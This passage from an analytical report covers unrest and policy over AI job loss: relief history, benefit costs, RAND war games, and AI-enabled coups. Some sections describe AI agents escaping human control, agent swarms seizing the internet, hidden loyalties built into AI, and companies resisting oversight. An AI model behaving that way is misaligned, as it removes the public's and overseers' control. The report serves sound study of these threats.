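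The occupations differ too. Threshing employed poor men with few skills, in villages where most people did the same work. AGI would first affect people who work at computers, many of whom have savings and live in cities with many kinds of employer. Caprettini and Voth's findings suggest that such people would be less likely to riot, because they could look for other work. The availability of other work did the most to prevent unrest in English parishes, but after AGI there might not be any. A displaced thresher could walk to a mill town that needed workers, whereas AGI could take an accountant's job and the office jobs she might have moved to, leaving her to compete with everyone else for manual work.

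Today's workers can vote and join unions. Americans can also take their complaints to legislatures, courts and public agencies, as the Skai commentary points out. Opponents of data centres have used their votes with some success. By August 2026 American local governments had adopted more than 500 restrictions on data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*. In Festus, Missouri, voters punished councillors who had backed a large data centre, according to Bug.hr's *Nova pobuna protiv strojeva*, a Croatian commentary. These political channels probably divert some anger from violence, but not all of it. Marshall, Michigan, banned new data centres for a year, and within ten days the police warned councillors of a credible death threat, though nobody knows which side it came from.

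A vote against a data centre also does little for someone whose job is at risk, because local employers can still use AI that runs in another state. National governments could tax or regulate its use. They can also pay people who lose their jobs, as Voth recommended in an interview with the American Economic Association. England had parish relief in 1830, but local landowners and farmers paid for it, so when a village lost its winter work, the same few people had to support more of the poor.

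The machines are now much harder to reach. A stocking maker could walk to the workshop and smash the frame that was driving down his pay. An office worker would not know which data centre ran the program that replaced her, and if she damaged it, the company could move the work to another. Substations and power lines are easier targets, but damaging them would also cut the neighbours' power. People who want to strike at AI may therefore attack the people they hold responsible. The Soufan Center, a US research group, studied a year of posts on X and Reddit and found that most violent threats were against infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware, but two of the three attacks in 2026 began at someone's home.

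## Relief in the 1930s and plans for AI job loss

At the end of 2026, AI had not put large numbers of Americans out of work. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports that unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent in November, from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but new claims for unemployment benefit had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years. Unemployment fell partly because the workforce shrank, as more people retired and the government cracked down on immigration. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that construction firms added 95,000 jobs and factories 101,000 in the first ten months of the year, partly because companies were building data centres for AI.

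These totals could hide trouble among people starting their careers. A graduate who has never had a job cannot normally claim unemployment benefit, so a hiring freeze hardly affects the number of claims. Economists have therefore studied young workers separately, and their results seem to conflict.

### What has happened to young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of their work AI could do and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as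 in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025. It came from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2 per cent, not by a fifth, because other occupations took on more young people.

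It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured this. Young people's employment growth differed by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. When the researchers allowed for education, interest rates and remote work, the difference shrank to 8 points, with a margin of error of about 11, so the true figure could be zero. Allowing for education may hide some of AI's effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. However, exposed and less exposed occupations had already begun to diverge in some ways before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys.

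Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, measured unemployment among graduates instead. They used the US government's household survey for June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates look for jobs. The sample was people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer studying. Their unemployment rate was 7.3 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent in the summer of 2022 and 7.8 per cent in 2024, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). The rate had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

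Both studies could be right. If a graduate who wanted to write software takes a job in a restaurant, the payroll records contain one fewer programmer, but the unemployment rate stays the same. If she goes back to university, she drops out of Fairlie and Wu's sample. The payroll study is better at showing which jobs have become scarce, and the survey at showing whether people have ended up without any work. Neither measures how disappointed people are when they end up outside the career they trained for.

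The Harvard economist David Deming suspects that remote work reduced junior hiring, because the decline started about six months before ChatGPT's release, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Companies may be reluctant to train a beginner they rarely meet. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between graduate unemployment and remote work. But in the payroll data, controlling for remote work alone reduces the difference only from 18 points to 15.

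The evidence will soon be out of date. The typical company's monthly spending on AI per employee doubled after the end of 2025, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*. Fairlie and Wu warn that later graduates could fare worse. A government that waits for proof of job losses may act too late to prevent them.

### What New Deal relief paid

The United States set up national relief for the unemployed in the 1930s, after unemployment reached about 25 per cent. Until 1932, people who lost their jobs depended mainly on local governments and charities. *Striking at the Roots of Crime* (Johnson, Kantor and Fishback, 2007) reports that relief in 114 large cities rose from $1.54 per resident in 1930 to $7.42 in 1932, measured in 1935 dollars. Cities could not sustain this spending. President Hoover lent some of them money in the autumn of 1932, and President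 Roosevelt took over most of the cost in 1933. By 1934, relief had reached $19.70 per resident, and the federal share had risen from 2 to 79 per cent in two years.

The Federal Emergency Relief Administration was the main relief agency at first. Local officials set a family's relief by estimating what a family of its size needed and subtracting its income. A family that they thought needed $50 a month and that earned $20, for example, qualified for $30. Many families got less because officials spread limited funds over more cases. Some received cash, food or clothing, while others had to work for their relief. *Newest on the New Deal* (2018) puts hourly pay on these work projects at one-half to two-thirds of the pay on other federal construction jobs.

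The Civil Works Administration was faster and more generous. It began in November 1933, paid local market wages, and employed about four million people within roughly two months. Roosevelt closed it in March 1934. From 1935 the Works Progress Administration hired people who were able to work, while states and cities again looked after most of the others. The Civilian Conservation Corps, a separate programme for young men, paid them $30 a month to plant trees and build parks, and sent most of it to their families.

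A typical family on relief in the 1930s never received more than 42 per cent of a factory worker's annual wage. But at its start, the federal programme distributed about 4 per cent of national income to as many as a quarter of American families.

The federal government took nearly four years to decide to provide relief, though it then acted quickly. Congress did not create permanent unemployment insurance until 1935, and most states paid no benefits until 1938 or later. If AGI arrived by the end of 2027, as Brundage predicted, governments would have to rely mostly on programmes that already exist.

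### Whether relief reduced crime

Roosevelt claimed in 1939 that his programmes had "struck at the very roots of crime". Johnson and colleagues tested this claim with police and relief records covering 81 large cities from 1930 to 1940. They examined how crime changed within each city as its relief changed, accounting for national events, police spending, local employment and whether the city permitted alcohol. Comparing cities directly would be misleading, because the government might send more relief to places with more poverty and crime.

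Ten per cent more relief was associated with about 1.5 per cent less property crime. An extra dollar per resident was associated with 13.6 fewer thefts, burglaries and robberies per 100,000 people, so preventing one crime took about $7,400 of relief, or $94,000 in 2000 dollars. That made relief a very expensive way to fight crime, though its main purpose was to feed people. Crime was more strongly associated with employment than with relief. One per cent more employment in a state was associated with about 1 per cent less property crime in its cities.

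In the 1930s, a dollar of work relief was associated with a fall in property crime 2.6 times as large as a dollar of direct relief, whose effect was not statistically significant. Johnson and colleagues think this is because work left people less time for crime. But direct relief generally excluded able-bodied men, who commit most burglaries, so the difference may partly reflect who received the money. This makes the result weak evidence that people who lose their jobs to AI should have to work for their benefits.

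The researchers also looked for changes in relief that crime could not have caused. They used cities' long-standing loyalty to the Democratic Party, which affected their share of federal money, and months of extreme rain, which stopped outdoor work projects. The estimated effect on property crime was somewhat larger but not statistically significant. Relief probably reduced theft, but the 1.5 per cent figure is imprecise. Less theft also doesn't necessarily mean less unrest, since a city with few burglaries can still have large riots.

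### Whether budget cuts cause unrest

In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth used reports in the *New York Times* to count demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 such events a year when public spending rose. The average was no higher in years with small cuts, but it was 2.7 when cuts exceeded 3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) and about four when they reached 5 per cent or more.

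A recession can cause both cuts and unrest, so Ponticelli and Voth controlled for economic growth and other differences. An additional cut of 2.5 per cent of GDP was then associated with 0.16 more incidents of unrest a year for every 10 million people. They also looked at cuts that a government seemed to have copied from its neighbours, since these were less likely to have been influenced by the mood of its own citizens. With this method, the estimated effect of the same cut was 1.7 more incidents, about ten times as many. The estimates may differ partly because governments avoid cuts when they expect unrest. The evidence that cuts increase unrest is fairly convincing, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

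Tax increases had no measurable effect on unrest. Raising taxes therefore seems less risky than cutting other services for a government that needs money for people displaced by AI. The link between cuts and unrest appeared only in democracies, perhaps because autocracies suppress protest. It was also stronger where more people had telephones, which could make protests easier to organise.

Most of the events were strikes, riots and demonstrations, and a peaceful demonstration is compatible with social stability. The study also measured the effects of spending cuts, which does not prove that extra spending calms people. Its results do suggest a danger in temporary relief for workers who lose jobs to AI, because ending the relief would be a cut. When France's prime minister, Alain Juppé, presented his austerity plan to parliament in November 1995, protests followed almost immediately, before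 most people could have felt its effects. Displaced workers might likewise protest as soon as a government announced that their payments would stop.

Both studies describe economies in which employers still needed people. Unemployment rose again in 1938, but war production in the early 1940s brought the jobs back, so relief only had to last until then. After AGI, employers might never again need the workers they lay off. Price Fishback, who co-wrote the crime study, points out in City Journal's *When Our Relationship to Government Changed* that the New Deal was a response to a very deep depression. AI could take over particular occupations while the rest of the economy grew, which would leave more money for relief but might make the people who lost their jobs angrier.

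### Three plans

Singapore already pays people who lose their jobs, whatever the cause, through its SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support scheme, which began in April 2025. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders called for large companies to give their workers a share of ownership in an October 2025 report on AI and jobs. OpenAI proposed in April 2026 that extra benefits start automatically when AI displaces enough workers and stop when conditions improve.

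| | Singapore | Sanders | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Involuntary job loss, for people who earned up to S$5,000 a month | Company size; nobody has to lose a job | Measures of job loss pass preset levels |
| Payment | Up to S$6,000 over six months | At least 20% of the company's stock | Temporary extra benefits; amounts left open |
| Who pays | The government | Existing shareholders | Taxpayers, with more of the burden on capital |
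| Cost | Roughly S$200 million a year | A fifth of the shareholders' stake | No overall figure |

An advantage of Singapore's trigger is that nobody has to prove AI caused the job loss. Economists with millions of payroll records disagree about AI's effect on jobs, so a benefits officer would struggle to determine whether AI was the reason one accountant lost hers. American experience with trade also supports avoiding a test of cause. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers qualified only if the Labor Department found that foreign trade had caused their job losses, and the department stopped accepting new cases in 2022. But Singapore's scheme requires a recent job, so it doesn't help graduates who cannot find a first one.

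Sanders's plan has a different gap, because it gives shares to a company's workers, and people displaced by AI no longer work there. If a company replaced nine-tenths of its staff, the remaining tenth would share the 20 per cent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, avoided this problem in an earlier plan, from 2021, which suggested an annual tax of 2.5 per cent on the value of large companies, payable in shares, and on the value of privately held land. He estimated that within a decade the tax could pay about $13,500 a year to each of 250 million American adults. That comes to about $3.4 trillion a year, and much of it would go to people who still had good jobs.

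Another option is wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone takes a new job at lower pay. It works only if there are other jobs to take. The American trade programme offered it to workers aged 50 and over, covering half the gap up to $10,000 over two years. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and that the scheme paid for itself.

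China puts more emphasis on keeping people employed. In July 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, allowed local governments with enough money in their unemployment funds to refund part of the previous year's unemployment insurance premiums to companies that laid off few workers. Small and medium-sized companies could get back up to 90 per cent, and large ones up to 50 per cent. The next month, in its plan for spreading AI through the economy, the State Council told officials to assess the risks to employment. In at least one case, labour arbitrators in Beijing went further. They ruled that a company that had switched to AI acted unlawfully when it dismissed a man who collected map data, because adopting AI had been the company's own choice. These measures may slow layoffs, but they could also make employers more cautious about hiring. That could hurt beginners, who are already having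 the most trouble in the American data.

### The cost of supporting five million people

Suppose that AI displaces five million American workers who earned $60,000 a year each, and that the government replaces 60 per cent of their pay. The annual cost is

5,000,000 × $60,000 × 0.6 = $180 billion

This is about 0.6 per cent of US GDP, far below the 4 per cent that New Deal relief distributed. The cost depends heavily on whether people find other work:

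| Support for five million workers | Payment per worker | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the old wage, all year | $36,000 | $180 billion |
| 42% of the old wage, the New Deal's upper limit | $25,200 | $126 billion |
| 60%, but everyone finds work after six months | $18,000 | $90 billion |
| Wage insurance for half the gap, if everyone finds work at $40,000 | $10,000 | $50 billion |

The government would also lose revenue. Employers and workers together pay 15.3 per cent of ordinary wages in Social Security and Medicare taxes, so the loss of $300 billion in wages would reduce revenue by about $46 billion, not counting lost income tax.

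But five million people are only about 3 per cent of the American workforce, and AGI could displace many more. Relief for 50 million people on the same terms would cost $1.8 trillion a year, about a third of what the federal government collects.

In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that AI companies might pay about 3 per cent of their revenue to the government for redistribution. If employers spent half of their $300 billion in savings on AI services, this tax would raise $4.5 billion, or 2.5 per cent of the relief bill. Covering the whole bill by taxing the employers' savings would require a rate of 60 per cent. The relief would be affordable only if AI also made the economy much larger, as its developers expect, and the government could tax the growth.

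### Status, waste and taxes

Money does not replace everything people get from work. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. Most families received a very small unemployment benefit that eventually ran out. People had much more free time, yet they borrowed about half as many library books and took less part in politics. The researchers found resignation more often than rebellion. Their study supports the view that unemployment damages people's sense of purpose, though poverty caused much of the distress and a payment of $36,000 a year might have prevented it.

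A government could offer useful jobs as well as money, as the New Deal did. But people often value work because somebody needs the result, and they may see little point in a job that AI could do better. Caring for children or the elderly might keep its value because many people would prefer a human to do it.

Bargaining power is harder to replace. Workers can strike because their employer needs them, but people who live on government payments have nothing to withhold. They can still vote, and they could own part of the economy through a fund like Altman's. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, so such a scheme can be popular and last for decades. But in 2016 the governor halved the payment when the state was short of money, and the courts let him. Ownership protects people only as far as they can stop politicians from redirecting the income, which may be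 harder once the economy no longer depends on their labour.

Critics of early relief have a good case on current figures, since a large programme in late 2026 would have few clear recipients. Governments also waste money when they hurry. In 2020 and 2021 the United States lent companies about $800 billion to keep staff on during the pandemic, and forgave most of the debt. David Autor and colleagues later estimated that only 23 to 34 per cent of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs.

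An automatic trigger would reduce this waste, but its level matters. If five million Americans lost their jobs at once, unemployment would rise from 4 per cent to about 7. If the losses were instead spread over two years, a trigger set at 5.5 per cent would take effect only after about 2.5 million people had lost their jobs. Many of them would have waited months for help, and the delay could also reduce public trust in the government. A lower trigger would sometimes respond to an ordinary recession, but that is a small drawback, because people who lose their jobs in a recession need money too. No trigger based on total unemployment would have detected the fall in young people's employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

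Governments can also prepare before paying any benefits. In 2020, Congress gave every unemployed person the same extra $600 a week, partly because many states' old computers could not calculate a percentage of each worker's former wage, so many people received more than they had earned at work. A promise to replace 60 per cent of wages would need better systems, which the states could build now for a small fraction of the cost of the benefits.

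Taxes may be the hardest problem for countries without large AI companies. If a Portuguese accounting firm replaces its staff with an AI model from a California company, Portugal loses the taxes on their wages while much of the profit goes to the United States. The American government is better placed, but it gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, and companies can move profits abroad more easily than workers can relocate.

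One answer is to tax AI services where the customer is, so that a company cannot escape the tax by moving its headquarters. The European Union already taxes digital services this way through value-added tax. The tax would raise prices for firms that buy AI services, and it would miss firms that run free models on their own machines. Foreign governments may also resist. In June 2025, Canada dropped its tax on large technology companies' digital revenue two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

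## War games of unrest caused by AI

A hostile government could exploit the anger of people who had lost their jobs to AI, especially if relief came late. RAND ran seven war games between June 2025 and April 2026 to explore how American officials might respond. In a war game, people play decision-makers in an invented crisis. The scenario was called Societal Warfare, and RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2026) summarises the results.

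### How the games went

In the scenario, China runs a coordinated propaganda campaign that exploits Americans' anger about losing jobs to AI and their doubts about its safety. Physical attacks on AI infrastructure follow. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. They acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis.

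Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the usual format in an earlier *Infinite Potential* report on a different scenario. A facilitator playing the national security adviser leads 10 to 16 people through two turns in two hours. In the first turn, an expert briefs them on the crisis, and they discuss responses and recommend one to the president. In the second, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they do the same. If the Societal Warfare games were of the usual size and nobody played twice, between 70 and 112 people took part.

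The players had to decide who was behind the trouble and what the United States should do. They stalled on the first question, known as attribution. Protest, foreign propaganda, computer break-ins and physical attacks were mixed together, and the players struggled to reach a decision in time for it to be useful.

The delay matters because the right response depends on the culprit. In Robot Insurgency, the scenario that Smith and colleagues studied, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players wanted to prepare for a conflict near Taiwan if China was responsible, but to seek China's help in locking down networks if AI agents had escaped human control, and the United States could hardly do both.

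Even a quick answer might not have helped the Societal Warfare players much, because they doubted that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would work against such a fast campaign. RAND's recommendations follow closely from the players' difficulties:

| Difficulty | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Slow attribution | Faster analysis, more sharing between agencies, and clear legal authority over foreign influence campaigns |
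| Weak responses | New ways to retaliate, agreements with AI companies and platforms before a crisis, and plans for escalation |
| Little knowledge of the AI systems involved | More government insight into AI development and supply chains, and written plans for incidents |
| Public distrust of government and AI companies | Retraining, education about AI, stronger communities and credible safety promises from companies |
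| Poor contact between Washington and the states | A named lead for campaigns that cross state lines |
| Little coordination with allies | Joint attribution and response, and permanent institutions to organise them |

### A method from the 1990s

RAND first used this kind of game to think about nuclear weapons after the Cold War. *“The Day After...” Study* (1993) reports on exercises that Millot, Molander and Wilson ran for the US Air Force. Teams of six to 12 people wrote three memos to an imaginary president. The first dealt with the day of a crisis, such as a new nuclear power threatening its neighbours, and the second dealt with the day after somebody used a nuclear weapon. For the third, the teams went back months or years, to "the day before", and considered what the United States could have done to prevent the disaster or limit the damage.

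The four scenarios covered the collapsing Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia. The 239 participants came from the Pentagon, Congress, the intelligence agencies, newspapers and research groups, including 39 from RAND. Millot and colleagues chose people who were likely to influence policy, and they said that their findings had no statistical relevance.

In *Strategic Information Warfare*, RAND soon applied the method to attacks on the computers that control electricity, money and air traffic. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations about AGI, according to its *“Day After” AGI Games*. The AGI version is shorter than the original, and only some sessions return to the day before.

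Events since 1993 allow a rough check on the method. Participants doubted that a world divided into nuclear haves and have-nots could last in its existing form, but it has lasted more than thirty years, and only North Korea has clearly joined the nuclear powers. The teams were better at listing possibilities. One of their three possible futures for the Soviet arsenal, in which Russia took over all the weapons, came true by 1996.

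### What the players could not test

The RAND games cannot show which response would work. RAND writes the second turn in advance, so the crisis gets worse whether the players choose sanctions or do nothing. Nobody plays China either. In 1993, Millot and colleagues considered giving the enemy its own team but decided against it because each game would then have gone differently, making comparison impossible. Leaving out an enemy team is reasonable for collecting opinions, but it means there was no Chinese player to back down or retaliate after an American threat.

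One of the players' main findings, according to RAND, was that hostile stories succeed because people already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the stories are convincing. However, the players never observed a campaign succeeding or failing; they were explaining a success that RAND had written into the scenario.

In real campaigns, foreign propaganda has apparently brought small crowds onto the street more easily than it has changed public opinion. In May 2016 Russian operatives used two fake Facebook pages to organise a protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston and a counter-protest across the street. They spent about $200 on advertising, and dozens of real people came. Gregory Eady and colleagues studied Russian accounts on Twitter during that year's US election. They reported in 2023 that 1 per cent of users had received 70 per cent of the exposure, and they found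 no measurable effect on users' attitudes or votes.

The choice of players matters too. RAND's list of players does not mention state officials, utility managers or AI company staff, so its findings about poor contact with the states seem to come mostly from players imagining the states' side. The U.S. Naval War College's *Navy-Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game* (2017) had a better mix for this purpose. Its 125 players came from 14 infrastructure sectors and from local, state and federal government, and they had to judge when a cyberattack becomes a national security incident.

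Players also tend to treat a new crisis like the last one. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider told the Hoover Institution that American officials in war games of the 1960s kept referring to the lessons of the Cuban missile crisis. Former officials playing an AI game may similarly draw on the 2016 election or the September 2001 attacks.

Players have had difficulty attributing attacks in several of RAND's scenarios. Faster, Please!'s *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions in which China develops an AI system that closes its networks to American spies. Cyberattacks on American industry follow, and the players cannot prove who launched them. Many still wanted to sabotage the Chinese system while they had the chance, which is roughly what the theory of MAIM predicts. RAND designed all of the scenarios, which weakens their agreement as evidence. In Robot Insurgency,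 for example, RAND deliberately withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn.

The games are more useful for finding missing preparations. If several experienced officials cannot say which agency should act, that is worth knowing even though they are not a random sample. Rich Girven, one of the researchers, describes the reports as "a growing body of evidence on how human reasoning operates under extreme technological uncertainty" (Girven). That description is fair as long as it refers only to the few dozen people who were invited and had two hours to take part.

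### Companies prepare for a revolt

On 9 October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for a public and political revolt after an AI disaster. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026) reprints the article. The executives think the most likely disaster is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even electricity and water. Many people in the industry told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months (between April and October 2027).

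The planning concentrates on Congress, whose members companies want to educate now in the hope of shaping the laws that would follow a disaster. The companies assumed that Democrats would do well in the November elections and then try to shut AI down quickly. Some Democrats have proposed a ban on superintelligence or a pause in advanced development. Members of both parties and some companies support a mandatory "kill switch". Experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system, and people can already download many capable models and run them on their own machines.

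OpenAI told Axios that it practises a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“*, from the Czech public television channel ČT24, concludes that the companies fear public anger more than the harm AI might do. The Axios article doesn't establish this, since a company can prepare for congressional hearings and also practise stopping a dangerous agent. But the article mentions no exercises with the utilities, police forces or state governments that would have to deal with the damage.

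The industry's forecast of a disaster is disputed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in September that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Greg Notch, of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI Disaster*. The forecast of anger is easier to believe. After the attacks on his home in April, Sam Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

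### From a rumour to an accusation

Suppose an insurance company in a small Ohio city replaces 900 office workers with AI soon after a data centre opens nearby, and China sees an opportunity. The events in this table are invented, but the powers and gaps are based on American law and practice.

| Day | What happens | Who has authority | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accounts in China claim that the data centre is poisoning the water | The social media company, under its own rules | A duty to tell anyone who runs the accounts |
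| 6 | The same people set up a local-looking page that calls a protest, and 400 residents come | City police | A quick way for the police to learn who runs the page |
| 9 | Hackers alter readings at the water company, which seem to confirm the rumour | The water company; the FBI can investigate | A dependable duty to report the break-in quickly |
| 12 | A bomb destroys the substation that supplies the data centre and 30,000 homes | City police and the FBI; the governor can call out the National Guard | Someone responsible for connecting the bomb with the hackers and the page |
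| 13 | The Principals Committee meets | The president | Evidence of who did it |
| 37 | The FBI names a Chinese contractor | The president, who can order sanctions or a cyber operation | Proof that the public can check |

On the first day, the social media company knows the most but has the least obligation to act. The Constitution prevents officials from ordering it to remove lawful posts, even false ones. The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force could have warned the company about the accounts, but the Justice Department disbanded it in February 2025. The State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation two months later. Trump administration officials argued that such work had led to the censorship of Americans. If the Chinese operators wrote their posts with an American AI model, the model's developer might also notice. OpenAI has published several reports on accounts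 it banned for similar activity, but it did so voluntarily and sometimes months after the event.

Neither Washington nor the states are clearly responsible for dealing with the break-in at the water company. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check the cybersecurity of their water systems. Three states sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October. Congress passed a law in 2022 to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was still writing the rules three years later.

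After the bombing, several agencies each have part of the evidence. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI investigates major cyberattacks, the Department of Homeland Security helps the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence pools intelligence. The directive covers neither a fake page nor a bomb. Meanwhile, the damage spreads because the substation also powered the water pumps. RAND warned in a separate study of infrastructure attacks that damage to one system will probably affect others.

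Naming a culprit on day 37 would be fairly quick. The FBI took 25 days to blame North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, and some security experts still disagreed. The public did not learn who had organised the Houston protests until about 17 months later. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, and more than ten years later nobody had been charged.

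Responsibility may also be divided. Perhaps the contractor ran the page and hired the hackers, but a local man who had lost his job built the bomb because he believed what he read. The 400 people at the protest would still be innocent. If Washington asked about the bombing through the new incident channel, Beijing could truthfully deny ordering it. A president who retaliated for the bomb would be punishing China for something it had encouraged but not done. Treating the bombing as an ordinary crime would ignore the campaign.

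### When stability becomes the pretext

The government could address most of these gaps by watching social media more closely, demanding companies' records, restricting protests near data centres, and letting a single federal agency take charge in an emergency. It could also use the same powers to silence its critics.

American presidents have looked for foreign involvement in protests before. In 1967, under pressure from President Johnson, the CIA began a programme later known as Operation CHAOS to find out whether foreign governments were directing the movement against the Vietnam War. The agency opened files on about 7,200 American citizens and indexed some 300,000 names. It repeatedly reported that it had found no significant foreign control. The programme nevertheless grew under President Nixon and lasted until 1974, because officials seemed to treat the lack of evidence as a reason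 to keep looking.

AI would greatly reduce the labor needed for such a search. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people in 1989, one for every 180 inhabitants, and still could not read everyone's letters, whereas software can read every public post in a country. The newsletter Platformer reported that three large American unions sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security in October 2025, alleging that the departments used AI for mass monitoring of people based on their political views. No court had yet established whether this was true.

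Honest officials would make mistakes too. Suppose that 10,000 accounts are arguing about the Ohio data centre and 100 of them are Chinese. A program that catches 90 per cent of the Chinese accounts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others would flag 90 Chinese accounts and 198 American ones, so most of the people flagged would be residents with a grievance. RAND's advice to treat public trust as a matter of national security carries a similar risk. RAND has retraining and honest companies in mind, but officials who see distrust as a security problem may start to treat distrustful people as security threats.

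A more extreme danger is that a small group could use AI to take over the state, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom could refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its commanders refused, and the coup collapsed on the third day.

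A plot is also easier to keep secret when fewer people need to know about it. If each member has a 2 per cent chance of giving it away, independently of the others, a plot of 100 people has a 13 per cent chance of staying secret (0.98¹⁰⁰). A plot of five people and many AI systems has a 90 per cent chance.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or a company's leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone could secretly build a hidden loyalty into AI that the army or the ministries later adopt. Or a few people could keep exclusive control of an AI system far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. A domestic emergency would make all three easier, because the government would want automated police quickly, would have little time to inspect what it bought, and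 would have a good excuse for secrecy.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on 26 games about economic and social disruption records repeated fears that a few AI companies could resist oversight and take control of the political process. A full coup using AI still seems some way off, since AI cannot yet do most of what soldiers and police officers do on the street. Governments are likely to misuse AI for surveillance first, because that requires no robots.

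### Would the safeguards hold?

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and independent experts to check the systems for hidden loyalties. They also want several groups to have access to the most powerful systems, and governments to buy AI from more than one company. Each of these safeguards would be harder to maintain in an emergency.

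A dispute in early 2026 gave some idea of what happens when a company refuses a government. Anthropic did not want the Pentagon to use its models for domestic surveillance, and the two failed to agree on a contract. Fortune (2026) reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he was declaring the company a "supply chain risk", and that OpenAI announced its own deal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told his staff that OpenAI's assurances about the deal were "safety theater". This dispute took place in peacetime, and a company that refused after a bombing would also be accused of protecting terrorists.

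The episode also reveals a conflict between two of the safeguards. Buying from several companies protects the government against a hidden loyalty in any one company's AI, but it also lets the government replace a company that refuses an order. Refusal would be a much stronger safeguard if all the main developers had the same rules and a law protected them from punishment for following them.

Checking AI systems for hidden loyalties takes more time than an emergency allows. This safeguard could work if the checks happened before a crisis, and the police and army could use only systems that had already passed. A president could still order an exception, but he would have to do so openly or persuade many people to keep quiet about it.

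Time limits on emergency powers vary greatly in strength. A US president can renew a national emergency every year, and presidents have repeatedly renewed one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Congress can vote to end an emergency early, but the president can veto that decision, as Trump did in 2019. In South Africa, by contrast, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and every extension after the first needs a larger vote, 60 per cent of the members.

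South Korea used a safeguard of this kind on the night of 3 December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, claiming to protect the country from North Korean communists and "anti-state forces". His decree banned protests and political activity. The constitution lets a majority of parliament end martial law, so lawmakers climbed over fences to get past the police, and staff blocked the doors with furniture while soldiers broke in through the windows. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

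The law worked in Seoul because people had time to use it. South Korea's Constitutional Court later credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Drones and automatic locks would have carried out the orders without reluctance, and police could have used a system that tracked lawmakers' phones to find and stop each of them. To keep this protection, a parliament could require human officers to make arrests and guard its building, and could arrange to vote elsewhere if it could not meet there.

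Courts are likely to be slower than parliaments. In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without warrants. The public learned of this from a newspaper in December 2005. Tamper-proof records of what officials asked an AI system to do would help judges afterwards, but would do little for someone the police had already locked up.

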